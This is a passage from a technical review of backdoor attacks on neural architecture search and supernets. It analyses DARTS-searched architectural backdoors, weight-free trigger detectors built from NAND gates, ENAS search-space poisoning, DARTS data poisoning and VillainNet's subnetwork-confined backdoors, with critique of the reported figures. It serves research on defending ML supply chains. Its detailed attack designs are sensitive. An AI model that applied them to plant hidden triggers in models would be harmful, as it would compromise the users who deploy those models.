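A few months before Pang and colleagues posted EVAS, Mikel Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to find architectures that respond to one fixed trigger. They describe this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (CVPR 2023), the paper that introduced the hand-built backdoor from the background section. Their search barely changed the network's predictions, and a little more training removed the effect. They blame the search space, which is plausible, but their search method may also be responsible.

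### The changed DARTS objective

In their version of DARTS, Bober-Irizar and colleagues still trained the weights only on the ordinary task, so any backdoor had to come from the architecture. They optimized the architecture scores for a new objective that used a copy of the validation set with the trigger on every image.

At first, the search maximised only the loss on triggered images, but this produced networks with a high loss on all images. A small trigger leaves most of an image unchanged, so the easiest way to raise the loss on triggered images is to choose a network that performs badly on every image.

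They then used the difference between the two losses. The scores $\alpha$ now minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}(w', \alpha), \qquad w' = w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),$$

where $w'$ stands for the weights after one more training step, as in ordinary DARTS. The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but it also describes the result as negative when the trigger does harm, which is only true in the order given here.

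Suppose a broken network has a loss of 2.3 on both clean and triggered images, while a backdoored one has a loss of 0.1 on clean images and 1.5 on triggered ones. The original goal favours the broken network, because 2.3 is more than 1.5, but the new goal favours the backdoored network, which scores −1.4 while the broken one scores 0.

This goal is easier to reach than the one in EVAS, because any misclassification of a triggered image counts as a success, while in EVAS the model must output a particular class.

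### The result on MNIST

Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran the search on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The search found architectures on which the backdoor loss was negative, meaning the trigger did some harm, but the loss fell only a few hundredths below zero. A difference of −0.03 means that the trigger typically lowers the probability of the correct digit by about 3%, for example from 95% to 92%, and the network still gives the right answer. If the trigger reduced an accurate network to guessing among ten digits, the difference would be below −2. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this experiment and states only that accuracy on triggered images did not fall significantly.

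Even this small effect did not last. In every case, fine-tuning removed it within a few passes over the training data.

The only backdoors from this search that survived used triggers outside the normal range of the data, such as negative pixel values when all real images have positive ones. A likely reason is that training corrects a network's responses only to inputs like those in the training data, which has no negative pixels. Such triggers have little practical use. Ordinary image files cannot store negative pixel values, so an attacker would need to feed numbers directly into the model, and a simple range check would catch the negative values.

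### Was the search space too limited?

Bober-Irizar and colleagues conclude that backdoored architectures need more complex connections and interactions between neurons than DARTS can search. Their own hand-built detector shows what is missing. In its first version, it converts each pixel value $v$, from −1 for black to 1 for white, into

$$(e^{v} - 1)^{10}.$$

A white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey one 0 and a black one 0.01. The improved version computes one signal for white pixels and another for black ones, averages each over small regions and multiplies the two. The product is large only where black and white pixels lie close together, as in a checkerboard. An extra connection feeds the original image to the detector, which adds its output to a layer near the end of the network.

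DARTS cannot build this because its list of operations contains no exponentials or powers, and its nodes add values but never multiply them. Each cell also receives only the outputs of the two cells before it, so the original image has no direct route to the later layers. A convolution could recognise a checkerboard if it had the right weights, but the victim's training determines the weights.

The diagnosis is therefore convincing for this kind of detector, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues did not test it. They could have tested it by adding the missing operations and connections to the search space and repeating the search.

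The search method may also have caused the failure. As the background section describes, DARTS can return poor cells even in a space where random search easily finds good ones. Its failure to find a backdoored architecture is therefore weak evidence that the space contains none.

The objective also has a weakness, because it measures the trigger's effect only at the current weights after one more training step. Suppose one filter in a convolution reacts to checkerboards at some point in training. The search can then increase that convolution's share, but the filter may soon change and the effect disappear. The objective doesn't reward architectures whose response to the trigger persists when the weights change. This could explain why fine-tuning removed the backdoors so quickly.

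### Three conditions for a lasting backdoor

Bober-Irizar and colleagues derived two conditions from their experiments for an architectural backdoor that survives retraining, and one for an attack that forces the model to predict a chosen class.

The detector should read the original image directly, and its signal should reach the output without passing through layers that can learn to cancel it. Detectors placed deeper in the network consistently failed. After retraining, even on the same data, the filters of a convolution can swap places, so an attacker cannot predict what any inner value will mean. The rest of the network can also learn to subtract the detector's signal if ordinary training images trigger it too often. The first hand-built detector had this problem because it reacted to any solid white patch.

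The victim trains the weights, so the detector must use only operations that have no weights or that work with any weights.

To make a model output a chosen class, an architectural backdoor has to treat the classes differently, but the final layer of an ordinary classifier treats them all alike. Only training determines which class each output represents, so a signal that enters before this layer can cause mistakes, but the attacker can't choose the resulting class. In one face-recognition network, a retrained model happened to label every triggered image as the actor Will Smith.

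The 2022 preprint and the published version report the same search experiment but differ on the conditions. The preprint requires a path without learnable parameters that could cancel the trigger. The published version relaxes this requirement if ordinary images rarely activate the detector. This is consistent with the hand-built backdoor, whose signal passes through trainable layers to reach the output.

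The preprint describes a backdoor that cannot target a specific class, and the published version adds a targeted one. To build it, Bober-Irizar and colleagues fed the detector's signal to a single output of a VGG-11. After they retrained the network from scratch on CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen class 100% of the time, whichever class they picked. They note that an inspector would find such an unusual output layer much more easily.

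### How much structure can do without trained weights

A search can find structures that perform a task without trained weights, so a searched network may be able to meet the condition that a detector work with any weights. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, gave every connection in a network the same weight and searched for a structure that performed well across several values of that weight.

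Gaier and Ha's search starts with very small networks. It changes them by inserting a node, adding a connection or replacing a node's activation function, the formula that converts the node's input into its output. It then tests each network with six shared weights between −2 and 2, and favours networks that do well on average and have few connections. The available functions include sines, steps and bell curves, and they suspect that this variety is important.

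The best network for MNIST had 1,849 connections. With a random shared weight, it classified 82.0% of the digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, but its accuracy varied a lot with the weight (a standard deviation of 18.7 points). With the best single weight it reached 91.9%, about the same as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights.

These networks do fail when each connection has its own random weight. On a task of swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, the best network averaged a reward of 515 with a random shared weight but only 57 with separate random weights. Gaier and Ha first tried to search with separate random weights. This seemed to work at one point, but a bug had given all connections the same weight.

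An architecture can therefore carry some behaviour by itself, but a searched backdoor might still not survive normal training, which gives each connection its own weight. A victim would also have less reason to choose these networks. Even with fully trained weights, the MNIST network reached only 94.2% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for a simple convolutional network, and gradient descent trained it less well than other methods did.

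When Gaier and Ha searched for architectures using only one weight value, such as 0.7, the search was faster and the result better, but the network failed completely if they changed the weight to 0.6. Testing each candidate with several values solved this problem. The modified DARTS tested each architecture only at its current weights, so it may have produced backdoors that were just as sensitive to changes in the weights. A search for a lasting backdoor could measure the trigger's effect over several separately trained sets of weights, though this would take much more computation.

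### A later search for detector parts

The published version of *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* predicts that architecture search could still produce a more practical attack. It suggests searching richer spaces, such as randomly wired networks, whose irregular connections could hide a detector and might provide the asymmetry needed for a targeted attack.

A later search did use a richer set of operations, but it looked for parts of a detector and not for whole networks. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, searched for ways to build a NAND gate, a logic element that outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Any logical rule can be built from NAND gates, including one that recognises an arbitrary pattern of pixels. One of their gates is

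$$\text{NAND}(a, b) = \text{sign}\big((1 - a) + (1 - b)\big).$$

If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0 and so is its sign. For any other combination of zeros and ones, the sum is 1 or 2 and its sign is 1. The gate has no weights, so training cannot change it.

The search tried random combinations of such operations and kept those that behaved like the gate. With four operations per gate, it found 1,067 exact solutions and 7,709 with a minor error. This problem is much easier than the one DARTS was used on, because a program can check a candidate on four pairs of inputs without training anything.

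Langford and colleagues then connected the detectors to networks by design. If $d(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, one of their constructions replaces the network's output $f(x)$ with

$$f(x)\,\big(1 - d(x)\big).$$

The trigger sets every output to zero whatever the weights are. It also blocks the gradient, so the network cannot learn from triggered images to undo the backdoor. In tests on CIFAR-10, twelve types of architectural backdoor all gave the attacker full control without lowering clean accuracy.

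These results support the view that the DARTS operations were too limited, since weight-free detector parts are plentiful when a search can use other operations. They do not show that a search for whole networks would assemble those parts into a detector and connect it to the output. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also uses a detector designed by hand. Its trigger changes each pixel by at most one brightness level, so that almost all pixel values become even numbers after scaling and rounding. Like the earlier detector, this detector has a direct connection from the image to a late layer.

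Langford and colleagues also loosen the direct-path condition. A detector can read any values whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights, such as the original image or the network's final class scores. One of their backdoors reads only the class scores and reacts when an image has features of three particular classes.

They overstate the result when they write that Pang and colleagues showed that architecture search can discover such backdoors. EVAS found a cell of ordinary trainable operations, and its attack succeeded on only about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images after retraining.

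### Fixed and input-aware triggers as search targets

EVAS meets none of the three conditions, yet part of its attack survives retraining.

| Condition | Hand-built detector | EVAS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path from the image | Yes, to a late layer | No |
| Detector that works with any weights | Yes | No known detector |
| Asymmetry between classes | Only in the targeted version | No |

Bober-Irizar and colleagues chose the checkerboard before the search, so the search had to find an architecture that would respond to a pattern with no meaning for the task. In EVAS, the generator instead adapts to the trained classifier and can exploit any weakness in it.

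This also explains how EVAS can target a class without any asymmetry in the architecture. The attacker and the victim both train on images with the same labels, which determine the class each output represents. A generator trained to make one network classify images as aeroplanes can therefore have some success on another network that has learned the same classes. But it is not guaranteed to work, whereas a weight-free detector can work with every possible set of weights.

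Pang and colleagues attribute the advantage of input-aware triggers to the generator's capacity, but fitting the trigger to the network may matter more than varying it for each image. Tao and colleagues optimised triggers against trained networks and found natural backdoors, including single patches that work on most images.

The two search experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they used different search spaces, datasets and search methods, and only EVAS targeted a particular class. A fairer comparison would run one search on the same cells with three kinds of trigger: a pattern chosen in advance, a single pattern optimised for each trained network, and a generator. If the optimised pattern did nearly as well as the generator, the DARTS experiment would have failed because it chose the pattern too early, not because it used the same pattern on every image.

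## Tampering with the search space, the search data or the objective

In the attacks described so far, the attacker runs the search and publishes the result. An outsider could also tamper with a search that the victim runs, by changing the candidate operations, the images used in the search or the score being optimised. Researchers have tested the first two methods and found that both can make the resulting networks less accurate, but neither planted a backdoor. Changing the score could in principle steer a search towards architectures that are easy to backdoor, though there is less evidence for this than a recent survey suggests.

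### Adding useless operations to the search space

In *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021) attacked ENAS, a search method in which a small network called the controller designs the candidates. For each layer, the controller selects an operation from a list and the earlier layers to connect. The list contains two sizes of convolution, two kinds of pooling and the identity, which passes values on unchanged.

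ENAS alternates between training the weights, which all candidates share, and training the controller. The controller's goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(m, \omega)\big],$$

where $m$ is a candidate proposed by a controller with weights $\theta$, $\omega$ stands for the shared weights and $R$ is the candidate's accuracy on validation data. Choices that lead to accurate candidates become more likely, and choices that lead to inaccurate ones become less likely.

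The attacker adds useless operations to the list. This requires access to the search code but no knowledge of the victim's data. Wu and colleagues expected a single useless operation to have little effect, because the controller would learn to avoid it, so they added many copies. If the list has $n$ ordinary operations and $q$ copies of a useless one, an untrained controller picks a useless one with probability

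$$\frac{q}{n + q}.$$

With five ordinary operations, six copies make this slightly more than half, and 300 copies make it 98%.

The formula applies only before the controller has learned anything. In theory the controller could still learn to avoid all 300 copies, but it has to learn about each one separately. It also gets few good examples. With 300 copies, only about one in five of the 12-layer candidates in these experiments would contain any ordinary operation at the start. The shared weights of the ordinary operations would therefore get little training, which makes those operations look worse than they are. Wu and colleagues also blame weight sharing for the damage, but they did not test a search without it.

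*Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2021) extended the experiments and averaged three runs for each setting. It added four kinds of operation: the identity, strong random noise, dropout and transposed convolutions, which normally enlarge a feature map. Dropout usually sets some randomly chosen values to zero during training, but here it zeroed all of them. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10, which was 25.3% without any added operations.

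| Operations added | Identity | Random noise | Dropout | Transposed convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30.9% | 46.7% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| 36 | 41.3% | 73.8% | 51.9% | 37.2% |
| 120 | 52.4% | 84.4% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| 300 | 68.0% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 64.1% |

The identity column shows most clearly that duplicates alone can mislead the search. ENAS already has the identity on its list of operations, so the copies don't change which networks are possible. The best network is still available, but the search no longer finds it.

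Wu and colleagues also concluded that a mixture of useless operations does more harm than many copies of a single one. Their numbers do not clearly support this, because they counted each group of four operations as one. The mixture gave a test error of 65.6% with 20 groups, which is 80 operations. Dropout alone gave 50.6% with 36 copies and 73.7% with 120, so 80 copies might have raised the error about as much as the mixture did.

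The errors may also overstate the damage to the architecture. Even the unpoisoned search ended with 25.3% error, while the ENAS network that Pang and colleagues trained for their study of AutoML risks had less than 5%. The published settings suggest that Saxena and colleagues tested networks with the weights from the search instead of retraining them. If so, retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it could not fix a network made almost entirely of useless layers.

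### Two operations instead of 300

Anyone who reads the list of operations would notice 300 extra entries, and Saxena and colleagues call that number unreasonable. They therefore looked for a smaller attack and found one that adds only two operations, a dropout that erases everything and a "stretched" convolution. It raised test error to 90.0%, from 19.8% in their comparison for this attack. A network that gives the same answer for every image would also have 90% error on ten equally common classes.

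The stretched convolution is a 3-by-3 convolution that reads points 50 pixels apart. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so eight of the nine points the convolution reads always fall outside the image, where the values are zero. It therefore works like a 1-by-1 convolution, which is an ordinary operation in many search spaces and should not be destructive. With six stretched convolutions and no dropout, the error was 42.9%.

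Saxena and colleagues attribute the collapse to the dropout operation, which they expected to produce zeros or invalid numbers. Standard dropout divides the remaining values by the fraction kept, so dropping everything means dividing by zero. Anything computed from an invalid number is also invalid, so if one reached the shared weights, it could ruin every candidate that uses them and leave the controller with no good candidates to learn from. This would explain why the error rose so quickly and stopped at 90%.

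It does not explain why six copies of the same dropout operation, without the stretched convolution, gave an error of only 37.6%. The combination seems to matter, but the published results do not show why. The attack may have caused a numerical failure in the program rather than misled the search, in which case a different implementation of ENAS might not be vulnerable.

In either case, the attack is sabotage and not a backdoor, because none of these operations responds to a trigger. The victim loses the time and computing power spent on the search, but is unlikely to deploy a network that is wrong nine times out of ten.

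### Searching for the worst architecture

Changing the search data is easier for an outsider, because many datasets come from the internet. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned images could make DARTS choose a bad architecture.

To learn what a bad architecture looks like, the researchers first reversed the search, so that DARTS adjusted the architecture scores to raise the loss instead of lowering it. They then trained the resulting architectures normally on CIFAR-10 and compared them with those from ordinary DARTS and with random choices from the same search space. Each figure is an average of five.

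| How the architecture was chosen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DARTS | 97.20% |
| At random | 96.88% |
| Reversed search | 93.46% |

The feature-extracting part of the worst cell from the reversed search had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling. The same part of the original DARTS cell has four convolutions.

The results also suggest that data poisoning can do only limited damage, because it can only change which architecture the search picks from the existing space. If the reversed search found nearly the worst architecture in that space, even a perfect attack would lower the victim's accuracy by only about four percentage points. The attack on ENAS could do much more damage because it changed the space itself.

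### Poisoning the images that DARTS uses

Coalson and colleagues then tried to make DARTS favour cells with few convolutions. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's search method in detail and can alter some of the images slightly, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The labels stay correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong.

DARTS raises an operation's score $\alpha_o$ if the gradient of the loss for that score is negative and lowers it if the gradient is positive. The attacker therefore changes the images to minimise

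$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{o \notin C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o} - \sum_{o \in C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o},$$

where $C$ is the set of convolutions and the sums run over all connections. Suppose that on one connection an image produces a gradient of −0.3 for pooling and +0.2 for a convolution. This contributes −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 to the attacker's loss, which is what the attacker wants, because DARTS would respond by raising the score for pooling and lowering the score for the convolution.

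These gradients depend on the supernet's weights, which the attacker cannot know exactly. Coalson and colleagues therefore made some of the poisoned images with a single fully trained supernet and others with six supernets from different stages of training. They compared this tailored attack with two simpler attacks, one that added random noise to the images and one that replaced the labels with random wrong ones.

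Each experiment ran the search on poisoned data, then trained the chosen architecture from scratch on clean data, so any loss of accuracy must come from the architecture and not from poisoned weights. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, one supernet | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Tailored, six supernets | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
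| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The tailored attack had no clear effect at any level and did no better than random noise. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to one point, a small loss but more than the search had gained over choosing an architecture at random. A victim with 5% or 10% wrong labels would have got better accuracy by choosing at random.

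### Why DARTS resisted, and why wrong labels did more harm

According to Coalson and colleagues, one of the two main reasons their tailored attack failed is that the poisoned images were too closely fitted to the supernets used to make them. The victim's supernet starts from different weights and is trained on randomly altered versions of the images, so the same image may produce different gradients.

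The other is that the attacker is trying to lower the scores of convolutions, while clean images raise them because convolutions reduce the loss on ordinary images. If 10% of the images are poisoned, there are nine clean images for each poisoned one. If each clean image raises a convolution's score by one unit on average, each poisoned image would have to lower it by more than nine units on average to reverse the trend.

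Wrong labels contradict what the images show, whichever supernet is used, and make the whole task more uncertain. Coalson and colleagues suggest that DARTS may then choose skip connections because they are less likely to add further errors. In the worst cell from this attack, one operation was a convolution and the rest were skip connections, while the worst cells from the other two attacks had three to five convolutions. DARTS tends to choose skip connections even on clean data, as the background section describes, so the noise may have strengthened an existing weakness.

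Wrong labels also have an erratic effect. Accuracy was slightly lower with 5% wrong labels than with 10%, and results varied more between runs than in any other test. Wrong labels are easier to spot than small changes to correctly labelled images.

These results do not rule out a data attack that steers the search towards backdoor-prone architectures. Such an attack would not need to lower accuracy, so it could conflict much less with the clean data. The EVAS cell, for example, was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than either random cell that Pang and colleagues compared it with. The attacker would still have to make poisoned images that work on an unknown supernet, and would need a measure of vulnerability that images can influence. Coalson and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the cells full of skip connections were easier to backdoor.

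### Other search methods

Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025) later expanded the study, under the same title, to cover four search methods and four poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy again fell only slightly, even when a large share of the data was poisoned, but the drop could cancel much of the benefit of searching.

Methods that train networks during the search were the least robust to poisoned data, because they rely on the data most. Training-free methods were the most robust, but the architectures they found performed about as well as random ones. These methods gained little from the data, so poisoning it did them little harm.

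Searches could even find architectures with improved accuracy when they used unrelated images, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. This suggests that much of what makes an architecture good does not depend on the details of the dataset, and that an attacker who can change only the data has limited influence over the architecture. A victim could therefore run the search on a small trusted dataset and use the larger, less reliable one only for training, though wrong labels there could still damage the weights.

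### Tampering with the objective

An attacker who can change how the search scores its candidates has more direct control. Suppose the victim's search ranks candidates by accuracy, and the attacker changes the score to

$$\text{accuracy} + \mu \cdot \text{vulnerability},$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the bonus. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.3% for the EVAS cell and at most 94.7% for the 32 variants they tested. An advantage of half a percentage point from the bonus would be enough to put the EVAS cell ahead of the most accurate variant, and the victim would see nothing unusual in its accuracy.

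Childress and colleagues list this as one of three ways to plant a backdoor through AutoML. The other two are poisoning the search space with building blocks that contain hidden triggers, and altering the AutoML software so that it inserts a block with a conditional shortcut into every candidate. They note that commercial search services rarely provide a verifiable log of the candidates they evaluated, so a changed score would be hard to notice.

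The categories are plausible, but the evidence cited for them is weak. The survey's table cites the EVAS preprint for the first and third categories and the published EVAS paper for the second, but these are two versions of the same study. That study partly fits the first category and does not fit the other two. The next table compares each category with the closest experiment discussed so far.

| Category in the survey | Closest experiment | Result |
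|---|---|---|
| Changed reward | EVAS, in a search run by the attacker | A cell that is easier to attack |
| Poisoned search space | Useless operations in ENAS | Lower accuracy, no backdoor |
| Inserted blocks | Hand-built detectors, added without a search | A backdoor that survives retraining |

The survey also describes EVAS differently from the original paper. Childress and colleagues write that the attacker adds a malicious term to the reward, and they attribute a dormant branch to EVAS. Pang and colleagues instead ranked candidates by their kernel score alone, in an unmodified search space, and did not find a dormant branch.

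Elsewhere, the survey calls the attack "DarkNAS" and cites the same two papers, but the name does not appear in the EVAS preprint. These citations lead to a single study of one attack, which does not hide a branch in the network. A reader of the survey could easily conclude that researchers had demonstrated several separate attacks on AutoML, including one that does hide a branch.

The EVAS attacker needs no access to the victim's systems and only has to publish an attractive architecture, whereas someone who changes the reward in the victim's own search must first gain access to the code. An attacker with that access might do better to insert a hand-built detector, which would give more reliable control than a cell that is only easier to attack.

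### Could a poisoned search space plant a backdoor?

In the ENAS experiments, the controller learns to avoid useless operations because they lower accuracy. It would not learn to avoid a building block with a hidden trigger if the block behaved like an ordinary convolution on clean images, because the two would score equally well. The attacker could add a few copies of the block to make its selection more likely.

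The main obstacle, which also limited the search for fixed triggers, is that most blocks receive only the output of earlier trained layers. A detector needs inputs whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the original image. In the NATS-Bench skeleton, a trainable convolution comes before the first cell, so no block in any cell receives the original image. A poisoned block would be more likely to work in a search space that includes the network's first layer.

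Altered AutoML software could avoid this problem by adding a direct connection from the image to the inserted block, but the change would be easier to find because the finished architecture would contain a connection that the search space does not allow.

### Other stages of AutoML

Even if the search is clean, an attacker can tamper with later stages. Childress and colleagues describe attacks on the compiler, the program that converts a finished network into a form that runs on a particular device. One of these attacks, ImpNet, inserts a hidden trigger detector during the conversion. The network's source code looks clean, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change. Unlike the attacks on the search space and search data, ImpNet plants a backdoor, but it acts after the search has ended and would work equally well on a hand-designed network.

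The survey is inconsistent about whether such tampering has been confirmed in practice. One passage calls models flagged by the security company Protect AI the first confirmed cases in the wild. Another, which is safer to rely on, treats them as suspicious rather than confirmed because no public analysis has shown that their suspected hidden branches can be triggered.

A supplier can also poison the data used to train a searched network before selling the network. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed such backdoor attacks in *An Interpretive Perspective*, targeting searched networks for industrial edge devices, which process data close to the machines that produce it. They consider third-party pretrained networks the most serious risk, since most users of these devices do not create their own models. The backdoor comes from the training data rather than the architecture, so retraining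 from scratch on clean data should remove it.

AutoML software may also choose the optimiser and tune the training settings. Tampering with these choices could affect the trained weights but not the architecture, and a user could replace the settings when retraining.

Federated search raises a different problem because several participants influence the result. In *Neural Architecture Search Driven by Locally Guided Diffusion*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that most searches for personalised federated learning run on a central server, and that searching on each participant's own device protects privacy better. Searching locally could also reduce a malicious participant's influence on other participants' architectures.

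There seems to be no published attack on such a search yet. The federated backdoor studies discussed earlier used fixed architectures. The DARTS results suggest that one participant among many would find it hard to change the outcome with altered images. But if participants send the server gradients for the architecture scores, a malicious participant can send false gradients without poisoning any images.

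## Backdoors that appear only in some subnetworks of a supernet

A DARTS search discards its supernet once it has chosen an architecture, but other users keep the supernet and run it because it contains many trained networks. An attacker can give such a supernet a backdoor that works only while a device is using certain subnetworks. Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) built this kind of attack in *VillainNet* and tested it on small image classifiers.

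VillainNet changes the training data and the weights, but it does not make the architecture itself easier to backdoor. Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove the backdoor. The attack works only if the image contains a coloured square and the device has switched to the targeted subnetwork, so the architecture is part of the trigger.

### Why people share trained supernets

A supernet used for search only has to rank candidates, but in one used for deployment, every subnetwork has to be accurate without retraining. Developers usually train the largest subnetwork first and then use its outputs to train the smaller ones. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, this process often takes more than 1,000 GPU hours, so organisations frequently share pretrained supernets.

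One supernet can serve many devices, with a small subnetwork for a cheap phone and a larger one for a fast phone. It can also serve a single device whose needs change. *Subgraph Stationary Hardware-Software Inference Co-Design* (Behnam, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that picks a subnetwork for each request, depending on how fast or accurate the answer must be, without having to store the subnetworks as separate models.

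The attack targets supernets of the once-for-all (OFA) type. These have five stages, and a subnetwork uses two, three or four blocks in each. If every block can have one of three widths and one of three filter sizes, it has nine variants, and the number of subnetworks is

$$(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4)^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}.$$

The subnetworks are nested. A smaller one uses the first few blocks of a stage and the first few filters of a layer, so every other subnetwork contains the smallest one's weights.

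### Why ordinary poisoning spreads

Oygenblik and colleagues first tried conventional poisoning on OFAMobileNetV3, a supernet of small networks for mobile devices. They trained it on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, then put a black square on 10% of the images and trained the whole supernet for ten more epochs. The trigger worked nearly 100% of the time in almost every subnetwork, so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of them.

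Training only a medium-sized subnetwork on the poisoned images did little to limit which subnetworks had the backdoor. Subnetworks in the supernet need between 123 and 445 million arithmetic operations per image, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time on every one that needed over about 150 million. This happened because the subnetworks are nested. The largest has 6.10 million weights, including all 3.25 million of the medium one, so training the medium subnetwork changes more than half of the largest one's weights.

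### Three distances for confining the backdoor

VillainNet also changes the training objective. The attacker trains the target subnetwork to give triggered images the attacker's label, and trains randomly drawn subnetworks to give the same images their correct labels. The correct labels count for more in subnetworks that are further from the target. Oygenblik and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

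- **Computation** is the difference in the number of arithmetic operations per image. It lets the backdoor spread to subnetworks of similar cost, which suits an attacker who wants to hit a device in a particular operating mode.
- **Architectural edits** are the differences in width and depth, added up over the stages.
- **Shared parameters** are the share of the target's weights that the other subnetwork also uses.

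Two subnetworks can be close in computation but far apart in edits. Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of a deep, thin subnetwork and a shallow, wide one that both need about 182 million operations. Their distance in computation is almost zero, but their distance in edits is 40% of the maximum.

The third measure, as printed, rises with overlap, so it measures similarity. If the objective uses it unchanged, it would put the most pressure on the subnetworks that share the most weights with the target, which are most likely to pick up the backdoor. This may be why the third measure confined the backdoor best.

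Under this objective, subnetworks that share weights must produce contradictory outputs. *SOLAR* (2025) notes that subnetworks can interfere with each other's training when they share layers, so an attacker might expect to lose some accuracy.

### Success on the target and leaks to other subnetworks

The main test used the computation distance and six target subnetworks for each combination of supernet (OFAMobileNetV3 or OFAResNet) and dataset (GTSRB or CIFAR-10). The attack success rate on the target ranged from 75.0% to 99.9% and was at least 98.8% in 14 of the 24 runs, which fits the paper's headline figure of about 99%. The backdoor could be planted in subnetworks of all six sizes, as expected if it depends on the weights and not on a weakness in one architecture.

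The smallest, medium and largest subnetworks usually responded to the trigger at close to the rate expected by chance when they were not the target. The two large exceptions were both in OFAResNet on CIFAR-10. In one run the attack also succeeded 99.4% of the time on the smallest subnetwork, and in another, the only one of the two that the paper discusses, it also succeeded 72.3% of the time on the largest.

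On GTSRB, clean accuracy stayed close to the original 96%. On CIFAR-10, the medium OFAMobileNetV3 subnetwork averaged 88.3% accuracy when the attack targeted a different subnetwork. When it was the target itself, it was 83.5% accurate, below the smallest subnetwork's 86.0%. A user who compared accuracy across sizes might notice this drop.

Oygenblik (2025), in *VillainNet Presented at CCS25*, reports that the conference's artifact committee gave the work its badge for reproducible results.

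### How many subnetworks a defender must test

To measure how well the backdoor stayed hidden, Oygenblik and colleagues attacked OFAMobileNetV3 on GTSRB and sampled 1,000 subnetworks after each attack. The share with a detectable backdoor, which they call granularity, was 0.994 for the naive attack and 0.004 for the best version of VillainNet.

| Target | Distance | Success on target | Highest success in sample | Detectable out of 1,000 | Average tries |
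|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | None | 94.3% | 65.4% | 10 | 100 |
| Smallest | Computation | 76.3% | 19.7% | 44 | 23 |
| Smallest | Edits | 81.5% | 20.9% | 6 | 167 |
| Smallest | Shared parameters | 83.1% | 18.3% | 13 | 77 |
| Medium | None | 95.9% | 82.1% | 46 | 22 |
| Medium | Computation | 91.5% | 46.1% | 67 | 15 |
| Medium | Edits | 89.1% | 37.7% | 32 | 31 |
| Medium | Shared parameters | 92.2% | 38.6% | 28 | 36 |
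| Largest | None | 97.4% | 44.9% | 43 | 23 |
| Largest | Computation | 80.6% | 8.5% | 66 | 15 |
| Largest | Edits | 88.6% | 14.5% | 36 | 28 |
| Largest | Shared parameters | 99.4% | 11.1% | 4 | 250 |

The last column follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a fraction $p$ of subnetworks is affected, the detector never makes a mistake, and the defender draws subnetworks independently at random. The average number of tries up to the first hit is

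$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The twelve values in the column average 66 tries, the paper's headline figure, which corresponds to $p = 1/66$, or about 1.5%. But the average share of detectable subnetworks is 3.3%, which corresponds to only 30 tries. The two averages differ because a few well-hidden backdoors greatly raise the average number of tries. Half of the twelve attacks need fewer than 30.

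An average of 66 tries also does not make detection reliable, as the paper suggests. With $p = 1/66$, a defender who tests 66 subnetworks still has a 36% chance of missing the backdoor. Finding it with 95% probability takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 197$$

tries, or about 750 if only 0.4% of subnetworks are affected.

### What counts as detectable

The counts of detectable subnetworks come from applying the known trigger, which a real defender does not have. A subnetwork counts as detectable if its attack success rate is more than two standard deviations above 3.34%, the average for a clean supernet. The standard deviation comes from the poisoned supernet, so the threshold differs between attacks. For the smallest target, the threshold is about 9.4% without a distance and 5.0% with the computation distance. The higher threshold helps explain why the attack without a distance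 has fewer detectable subnetworks, although its worst leak is much larger.

For the best-hidden backdoor, the threshold is only about 4.1%. A subnetwork in which the trigger works on 4.1% of images barely has a backdoor, and a detector that looks for a working trigger would probably miss it. In the nine attacks that used a distance, the trigger worked at most 46.1% of the time in any sampled subnetwork. A defender whose detector needs a success rate above 50% could have tested all 1,000 samples without finding anything. The figures of 66 and 250 may therefore be far too low for random testing with existing detectors.

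Real detectors also take time and make mistakes. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that Neural Cleanse took an average of 4,383 seconds to check one GTSRB model. At that speed, 66 checks take about 80 hours and 250 take nearly 13 days, though a defender could run them in parallel. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged 12.8% of the clean GTSRB models. At that rate, checking 66 subnetworks of a clean supernet would produce about eight false alarms.

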